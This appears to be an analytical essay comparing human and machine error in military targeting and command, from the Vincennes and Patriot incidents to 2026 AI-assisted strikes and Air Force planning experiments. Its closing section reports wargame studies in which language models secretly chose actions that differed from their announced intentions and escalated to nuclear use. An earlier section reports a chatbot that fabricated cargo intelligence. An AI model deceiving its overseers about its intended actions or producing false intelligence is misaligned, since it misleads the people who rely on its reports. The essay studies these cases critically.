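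### Bad generals or bad organisations

In *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (1976), the British psychologist Norman Dixon, a former army officer, argues that incompetent generals are rarely stupid but often have an authoritarian personality, with a strong need for order and approval and a great fear of failure. Such people tend to ignore unwelcome information, underestimate the enemy and persist with a failing plan. Armies attract them by valuing obedience and tidiness, and promote them in peacetime, when these qualities look like competence. Dixon cites General Arthur Percival, who resisted building defences on the north of Singapore because he thought they would be bad for morale. Japan captured Singapore in 1942.

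Dixon's account is plausible for some commanders, but it relies on the life stories of generals who failed. To show that personality caused the failures, he would need to compare them with a fair sample of generals who succeeded, some of whom were also rigid and vain. Zeira fits the theory only in part. The Agranat Commission described him as an officer of "outstanding intellectual ability" with too much self-confidence, which resembles Dixon's account. But Zeira had been in the post for only a year, and the analysts had adopted the conception before he arrived.

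In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch consider this approach too narrow. They ask what tasks each level of command had to perform and where the work broke down. They identify three kinds of failure. A military can fail to learn from available experience, as the American navy did when it responded slowly to German submarines in 1942. It can fail to anticipate what an enemy is likely to do, as Israel did in 1973. It can also fail to adapt when events turn out differently than expected, as in the British landing at Suvla Bay, Gallipoli, in 1915. Cohen and Gooch think France suffered all three failures in 1940, which helps explain why its defeat was so complete.

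The official inquiries mostly support Cohen and Gooch. In all four cases, information that might have prevented the mistake was known to somebody in the organisation or recorded by a sensor. After the Agranat Commission criticised the reliance on a single body to evaluate intelligence, the foreign ministry set up its own research department. Zeira and the chief of staff were replaced, but according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, a state comptroller's report on a 1978 operation in Lebanon found conditions in the army unchanged.

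Their theory is hard to disprove, because after a defeat analysts can nearly always find something an organisation failed to learn or anticipate. It can also lead people to excuse individuals too readily. The F-15 pilots worked in a badly run operation, but they also broke a rule they knew.

The two explanations have different implications for replacing a general with a machine. If Dixon is right, a machine might do better because it has no career to protect and no fear of humiliation. But a general with a different personality might also do better, and armies could select for that personality. The officers who chose and configured the machine would also come from the institution Dixon criticises, and they might prefer one that produced the decisions they already favoured.

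If Cohen and Gooch are right, replacing one person leaves most of the causes in place. In Kunduz, a machine that followed the corrected coordinates would have spared the hospital but still carried out an attack that the ground commander had no authority to order. An automatic check against the no-strike list looks more promising because it would repair the step that failed. The check would depend on someone keeping the list up to date and getting it to the aircraft.

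### Ramos's mistaken shooting

Some people who have made such mistakes still want a person to decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

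"Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos writes. But the inputs may have been less independent than they seemed, because the intercepts had led the platoon to expect an enemy nearby, which could have influenced how both the snipers and the machine-gunners interpreted the movement. A machine using only their reports might have made the same mistake with more confidence, though one with its own sensors, or with the positions of all the Rangers, might have avoided it. Ramos accepts that AI could have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions.

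Ramos nevertheless thinks it would be a mistake to let the machine make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few objects to misidentify. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers have to infer what the child intends from context and behaviour, whereas a computer compares the image with statistical patterns. Ramos considers this a permanent limit and says the problem is judgement, not a shortage of data or computing power.

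His experience supports part of this argument, because it shows how confusing close combat can be and that several reports can agree and still be wrong. It does not show that a person would judge better than a machine, because a well-trained person with good support judged wrongly. For that part, he relies on his claim that AI "computes; it does not judge", which describes how a machine reaches an answer but not how often the answer is right. His acceptance of responsibility is a separate reason for having a person decide, and it would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

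## Failures in which people and automated systems acted together

Ramos had to rely entirely on other people's reports. When a crew also uses a computer, the computer's recordings can let investigators compare what it showed with what people thought it showed. The two sometimes differ so much that writers cite the same incident as an example of both trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little.

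### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles.

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, treats the disaster as a case of over-reliance on automation. She writes that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. Kahn and colleagues use the incident to illustrate algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

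The Navy's formal 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not fully support either account. The ship's recorded data show the aircraft climbing steadily at a normal speed for an airliner and sending a type of transponder code that civil aircraft use. But military aircraft can send that type of code too, and the radar could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter. Aegis displayed data consistent with an airliner, but the crew had to decide what each aircraft was.

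The crew's mistake began when an operator reported a second type of code, which only military aircraft use and which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings contain no such code from the airliner. The investigators thought the operator had aimed the identification equipment at the airliner near the runway and had not moved the aim as it flew away. The equipment then probably picked up a real signal from a military aircraft still at the airfield, which the operator attributed to the airliner.

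The crew in the ship's control room then repeated the F-14 label to one another. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide. Someone warned him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Others reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, although the recordings show it was still climbing. The crew radioed warnings, many of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and got no reply. Rogers then authorised the launch of two missiles.

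Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they feared, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". He also concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. These findings support Kahn and colleagues on the altitude, because the crew trusted the system too little and got the altitude wrong while the correct figure was on their screens. Kania's account fits the military code better, because within a few minutes of that error the same crew trusted the system too much and accepted the code without checking which aircraft had sent it.

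Poor design can contribute to errors even when a system works as intended. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty found no fault in Aegis but still recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway examined another possible cause. The ship's computers had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number was later assigned to an American aircraft that was descending far away. A crew member who typed in the old number would have read out the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

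The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. He was not fighting gunboats at the time, as Rogers was, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, his judgment suggests that the available data did not make firing unavoidable.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Kania attributes both incidents to "naïve trust in the system" and inadequate preparation of its operators. Official inquiries also criticised the operators' trust but found several other causes.

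The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British board of inquiry, Patriot's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and were not tailored to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have reclassified it.

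On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready as a precaution, and nobody gave an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew were on the loop and had the authority to stop the engagement, but they did not realise that readying the launchers would start it.

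The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust its software, an approach suited to defence against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 allied flights. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 missile warnings would still have been false. A crew who had trained mainly against simulated missiles would have had little reason to expect so many false warnings.

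Patriot therefore needed different settings for this war, or crews who understood how much the mix of missiles and aircraft affected the reliability of a warning. Telling the crews to be more sceptical would not have been enough, because with a minute left, no link to other units and no signal from the Tornado's transponder, they would have had almost nothing to check the label against. Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but a real missile could have killed the crew while they waited.

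### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov decided it was a false alarm. By his own later account, he telephoned his superiors and told them the system had malfunctioned, although Keating describes him as deciding not to alert them. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

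Kania calls Petrov's decision "a guess and gut instinct" but also gives the reasoning behind it. A real American first strike would have involved a very large number of missiles, because five would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Petrov also knew that the system was new and had faults, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. These were good reasons to doubt the alarm, although he later said he had never been certain.

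The incident is the most popular example used to argue for keeping a human in the loop. It is good evidence that a person can use knowledge that a warning system lacks. It is much less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because if he had reported an attack, more senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and they too might have waited for the radar. Kania points out that another officer might have trusted the system. That is to Petrov's credit, but it also means that a safeguard is unreliable if it depends on who is on duty.

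Despite their different reputations, Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted a machine's data in light of what they expected an enemy to do. Petrov correctly discounted the alarm because he did not expect an attack with five missiles, while the Vincennes crew expected an F-14 and wrongly discounted the altitude data. A general instruction to question the machine would have helped Petrov, but it might have made the Vincennes crew even more confident in their mistake.

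Petrov could compare the satellite warning with data from another type of sensor. If the Patriot crew had been able to do the same, the Tornado might have survived. Kania recommends building such redundancy into AI-enabled surveillance, with several ways to check a system's output against reality. Designers could also turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule that treats a warning of only a few missiles as unconfirmed until radar detects them. But an enemy who learned of the rule might exploit it by starting with a small attack.

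### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, while *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168. Most of the dead were children, and reports put their number at no fewer than 120 or 123.

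The records behind the strike were out of date. The Pentagon received a warning beforehand that the data were inaccurate, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Russian site ИноСМИ (2026) translated as *Обо всем знали*. The Decoder describes a missed note saying that one of the targets was a school. The organisation therefore already had information that could have prevented the strike, as it did in Kunduz, but the information did not affect the decision.

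Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. This could mean that Maven only displayed an entry from the official target list, in which case officers using a paper list could have made the same mistake. Or Maven may have moved the entry up the queue, matched it with a missile, or combined it with other records in a way that made the file look more reliable than it was. No published record shows which of these happened, whether the approving officer saw the note, or how long anybody spent on the file.

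Maven's involvement in the strike reveals little about the cause, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, as Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). It would be more useful to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The outdated entry would still have existed. But if CSIS's comparison is correct, American forces could not have hit 1,000 targets on the first day without Maven. A slower campaign might have left more time to check this target, or might never have reached it.

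Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is likely, because Maven recommends targets and leaves approval to an officer. Confirming this would establish that a person had decision authority, but not what influenced that person's decision.

The Pentagon has not released its own explanation. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in an internal review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline mentions only AI. The officials' full list is more informative because the causes could have reinforced one another. An office that has lost staff has more reason to rely on software and fewer people who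 might notice that an image is old.

The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A separate intelligence review was still incomplete in July. DeCamp (2026) notes in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible, but by mid-October the administration had still not admitted it. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished on 23 October.

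Central Command tightened its targeting rules anyway and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven's new warnings about inconsistent intelligence could catch an old entry that conflicts with a new image. They would probably help less if the main problem was that nobody had taken a new image or that nobody acted on warnings. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. More software will not quickly replace those people, though it might help the ones who remain work more effectively.

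Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after serious harm to civilians. A pause might have protected other sites with equally old records. It would also hamper military operations, especially on the first day of a war, and an enemy could try to trigger one with a false report. An audit has fewer drawbacks because investigators can do most of it while operations continue.

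### A false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September and based on four anonymous sources.

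*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst in Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

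One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship on a false accusation would certainly have caused a serious dispute, but how China would have responded is unknown. It is also unclear how close the boarding was, because "preparing" could mean minutes or hours. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. The analyst's exact questions are not public, nor is the reason the officials looked again. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

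Keating thinks the incident looks like "a textbook example" of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, who seems to have accepted a wrong answer, but it is less clearly right about everyone else. The people who sent the aircraft read what looked like an ordinary intelligence report and may not have known that AI had any part in it. They trusted a familiar format and the analysts who normally produce such reports. Training them to be wary of chatbots would have made little difference unless the report had listed a chatbot as the source.

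Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the source. The second use of AI in this case illustrates her point. An analyst who writes a report by hand must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, and may notice that it does not. Software can produce the explanation without anyone working through the reasoning.

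The officials who stopped the operation could still reach the original intelligence and had time to read it. This is some evidence for human review, but only for review that goes back to the source. Several people had presumably read the report beforehand, but the aircraft still took off. CNN reported that there is no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information.

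Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access to investigate this report and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators relied on press accounts and did not establish the failures independently.

### Human error or machine error

In each of these incidents, an investigator could truthfully describe the failure as human error or as an equipment fault, but the two descriptions lead to different remedies.

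| Incident | As a human failure | As a system failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The crew misread the altitude, so train them to work under stress | The screens hid the climb, so redesign them |
| Patriot | The crews trusted false labels, so teach them when to doubt | The missile criteria were too broad, so narrow them |
| Petrov's alarm | Another officer might have believed it, so choose and train officers carefully | The satellites mistook sunlight for missiles, so add another sensor |
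| Minab | Staff left a record out of date, so hire more analysts | The software did not stop an old entry, so add automatic checks |
| Chinese ship | The analyst did not check the answer, so require checks | The chatbot gave a false answer, so restrict or improve it |

People choosing between these descriptions often have an interest in the result. A manufacturer would prefer to hear that its system worked as designed, and a commander might prefer to blame the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. That human limitation is also a fault in the design of the whole operation, because people decided how many targets the system should produce and how many reviewers to assign. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that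 leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

The inquiry into a more recent shootdown supports both descriptions. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members survived. In its report, the Navy said the captain had "low situational awareness" and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew wrongly believed that the link and the identification equipment were working, and the two American jets that the ship targeted appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Addressing both problems would require repairing the link and ensuring that captains notice when it fails.

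Asking what percentage of such a failure was human makes little sense when the accident required errors by both the system and the crew. Suppose a system gives a false label in one engagement out of 100, and the crew fail to catch one false label in ten. They will then attack the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements. Halving either rate halves the number of accidents, so the better remedy is the one that does this more reliably and costs less. Deciding whom or what to blame does not identify that remedy.

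The two rates can also affect each other. If engineers make false labels ten times rarer, crews may stop looking for them. If the crews then miss half of the false labels, they will attack the wrong target once in 2,000 engagements. Accidents would only halve, although a test of the software alone would show a tenfold improvement.

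## Does the record of human error support automation?

The record of human error in war can't show on its own that machines would do better. That also depends on how often machines would go wrong at the same tasks, and the evidence on that is newer and much thinner. Some optimists about military AI still conclude from people's mistakes in war that machines could hardly do worse, as Johnson notes in an article for the European Leadership Network.

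### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case for machines in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which dates from about 2010. Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, only to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The argument has four premises:

1. Soldiers often kill or mistreat civilians because they are afraid or angry, or because they see what they expect to see.
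2. Engineers can build machines without these weaknesses.
3. Such machines would break the laws of war less often than soldiers in the same circumstances.
4. Armed forces should give decisions about force to whoever breaks those laws less often.

Arkin relies heavily on the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq for his premise about soldiers. Some of the soldiers and Marines surveyed admitted misconduct. More than a third thought torture should be allowed in some circumstances, and 17 per cent agreed with treating every non-combatant as an insurgent. About three in ten had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, despite their training.

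Arkin expects robots to have several advantages. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It need not distort new information to fit a fear, as the crew of the Vincennes did. It could also combine data from more sensors than a person can follow, and report abuses by the soldiers working beside it.

The most persuasive argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to be certain about an approaching car may die, whereas a robot that waits too long costs only money. Arkin adds in *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* that robots have no inherent right of self-defence, so a commander can sacrifice them to protect civilians. But much of this benefit comes from moving people out of danger, and a remote-controlled robot does that while a person still makes the decision. The benefit also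 shrinks when the machine is guarding people, because if an air-defence battery waits too long, an incoming missile may kill everyone behind it.

The step from the second premise to the third is weaker, because a machine without fear or anger can still fail in other ways. Arkin's own list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from non-combatants, turning the laws of war into rules a machine can apply, and settling who is responsible for what it does. AI has improved a lot since then, but identifying combatants is still difficult when they wear no uniform.

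Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war. Some, such as revenge, depend on emotion. Others, such as forcing a population to comply or gaining a strategic advantage, are policies that leaders can adopt calmly. Arkin would build legal limits into the robot, but a government that wanted to kill civilians could probably remove those limits. Its robots might then carry out its orders more reliably than troops, some of whom would refuse.

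Emotions do not always make people more dangerous, either. Johnson points out that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they watch. Johnson uses this against critics who assume that remote warfare removes human feeling, but it also counts against Arkin's argument, because such bonds might make a pilot more careful.

### What a fair comparison needs

Whether machines would break the laws of war less often than people is a factual question, best answered by giving both the same task under the same conditions. The Iraq survey does not provide this comparison, since some of what it measured, such as how many soldiers had hit or kicked a non-combatant, does not apply to a missile battery. A program that identifies vehicles in clear daytime images is also doing a different task from a soldier who identifies them through dust while under fire. The people tested should have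 good decision-support software, since a person using such software is often the realistic alternative to an autonomous system.

A fair comparison of human and machine error counts every decision, because ten wrongful attacks in 100 decisions are a much more serious problem than ten in 100,000. The known cases of human error come mostly from inquiries into failures. Published evidence about machines may instead favour successes, because companies and armed forces like to publicise successful demonstrations.

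Finally, any comparison of human and automated decisions has to weigh missed threats against wrongful attacks. Until someone decides how much each error matters, a test cannot always show which decision-maker is better overall.

### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are hostile. People find 80 of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flag 90 harmless ones. A machine finds 90 and wrongly flags 45. Because the machine is fast, the force then uses it to judge 10,000 similar vehicles.

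| | People, 1,000 vehicles | Machine, 1,000 vehicles | Machine, 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles found | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Harmless vehicles wrongly flagged | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 450 of 9,000 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are hostile | 47% | 67% | 67% |

On the same 1,000 vehicles, the machine is better in every respect. When it classifies 10,000, its error rate is still half the people's, but it wrongly flags five times as many vehicles as they did among 1,000.

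Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The people classify about 89 per cent of the vehicles correctly and the machine about 94.5 per cent. But a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate than the people, at about 90 per cent, and would miss every hostile vehicle.

Whether the machine's speed helps or harms civilians depends on whether people would eventually have judged the other 9,000 vehicles. If so, they would have wrongly flagged 900 vehicles in total, and the machine wrongly flags 450 fewer. If the force would have left the other 9,000 alone, the machine adds 360 wrongful flags to the 90 that people would have made. On the first day of the Iran war, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which suggests that armed forces use at least some of the extra speed to attack more targets.

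The weight given to each type of error can reverse the result. This example assumes that the force attacks every flagged vehicle, and it leaves out the legal limits on such trade-offs. If each hostile vehicle destroyed counts as a benefit of one and each wrongful attack as a harm of one, the people do slightly more harm than good, while the machine judging 10,000 vehicles does twice as much good as harm. If each wrongful attack counts as a harm of three, both do more harm than good, and the machine's net harm is more than twice that of the people because it makes so many more attacks.

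In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro proposes that the armed forces set this weight in advance. Johnson asks which moral code engineers should build into such a system, and doubts that encoding one would resolve the underlying disagreement. Soldiers who decide for themselves also apply some weight, but they rarely have to state it as a number.

As in the white-van example, most flagged vehicles are harmless when hostile ones are rare. If only ten of 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the machine would find nine and wrongly flag about 50, while people would find eight and wrongly flag 99. The machine would still do better than people, but a system that seemed good enough at the start of a campaign may not remain so as successful attacks make hostile vehicles rarer. Tests on a range full of targets will not reveal this problem.

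### One flaw in every copy

Average error rates also don't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose a force has 100 checkpoints, and one harmless water tanker passes each of them every day. If people wrongly flag one tanker in ten, independently of one another, they will make about ten mistakes a day and almost never more than 20.

Now suppose that the same software runs at all 100 checkpoints and errs half as often, but only in unusual weather that makes a tanker look like a missile launcher. It makes no mistakes on 95 days out of 100 and flags every tanker on the other five. The average is only five mistakes a day, but on one of those five days the force could attack 100 tankers before anyone realised what was wrong.

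Shared flaws also make double-checking less useful. If two people have to agree before flagging a tanker, and each errs independently one time in ten, they will both be wrong one time in 100. If the software errs five times in 100, two copies of it will both be wrong five times in 100, because the second repeats the first one's mistakes. The two people together are then safer than the two copies, even though each person is less accurate than the software.

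People's errors are not fully independent either. Israeli analysts shared a mistaken assumption in 1973, and two officers who have heard the same briefing may misread a vehicle in the same way. A software flaw may also be easier to correct, because engineers can update every copy at once, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer. Using software from different suppliers may reduce the risk of shared errors, but less so if the suppliers trained their models on the same data.

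### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has run some of the few direct comparisons between people and machines on command tasks. In 2025 it held three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), experiments that each brought companies and military personnel to Las Vegas for about two weeks. The companies wrote AI tools for one part of the planning process, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations, tried the tools in simulated combat.

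In the first, American and Canadian battle managers had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to events, from attacks to rescues. They worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been without the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the people alone, with a similar rate of errors. Practice on the first scenario may account for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

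The second experiment, in July, was about choosing weapons for targets. Six companies and a team of Air Force engineers took part. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He again said their error rates were similar to people's.

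Major General Robert Claude gave a less favourable account. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the reporter calculated from Claude's figures that the software was 400 times as fast. The two officers were probably measuring different things, since the 400-fold figure compares how fast plans are produced, which is a poor guide to how soon a battle manager has one worth using.

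If the machines had the same error rate as people and produced 30 times as many solutions, they also produced about 30 times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. The tools therefore ranked their solutions, and in practice the ranking would determine which ones people read.

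This experiment also produced an example of a repeated flaw. Ohlund said that one correction to a company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A single fault therefore caused at least two-thirds of the tool's bad recommendations. Correcting such a fault can greatly improve a tool, provided engineers find it before an enemy does.

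In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel competed with AI tools to write courses of action for problems such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard (Henley 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

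Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people tended to forget but the best tools retained. The company behind the 97 per cent result had also reorganised all the data so that its software could read them.

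The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, whereas the 48 per cent describes people in general. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or typical tools against typical teams. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans. The measure also treats a plan that wastes fuel and one that loses an aircraft as equally invalid. A viable plan does not necessarily protect civilians, so the result is little evidence for or against Arkin's claim that machines would obey the laws of war better than people.

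Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than a list of famous disasters. People and machines were given the same problems and the same briefing, and the evaluators scored both sets of results. Real wars also force staffs to handle unfamiliar problems under pressure, so the conditions that disadvantaged people were not entirely artificial. The result is good evidence that software can help staffs write plans quickly when its data are in order, but much weaker evidence for letting software choose and carry out a plan.

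Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. If software performed every step with 97 per cent reliability, and nobody caught its mistakes, about 67 per cent of plans would contain no errors. This assumes that the errors are independent and that each one matters.

In May 2026 the Air Force began linking steps, with tools from different companies identifying possible targets or other objects, matching forces to them and writing courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one battle manager said his team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund said analysis was continuing but decisions were clearly faster. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another DASH, in which a member of the Space Force led the crew, but gives no accuracy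 figures. The public evidence for speed is therefore still much stronger than the evidence for accuracy.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how large language models handle decisions normally made by presidents and senior commanders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models. Both teams used models of roughly the GPT-4 generation, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

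In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

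At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly escalated lesser nuclear actions to represent accidents.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result still suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

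These simulations cannot show whether machines are more reckless than people, because no people played. Payne describes the rate of nuclear use as remarkably high by historical standards, but the rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Real leaders who use nuclear weapons can expect very different consequences. People playing the same game might also have escalated, especially since nobody would die. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran every game in English, which matters if a model's restraint varies by language.

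The differences between the models are more informative, since they all played by the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how an armed force's system behaves in a crisis, even if its instructions stay the same.

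Payne also raises a difficulty for Arkin's argument. Fear can lead a soldier to shoot too soon, but it also influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the taboo against nuclear weapons may partly depend on it. A machine without fear might therefore be safer at a checkpoint but more dangerous in a nuclear crisis. The long game between the two copies of GPT-5.2 suggests that machines can show restraint without fear, at least when they are under no pressure to win quickly.

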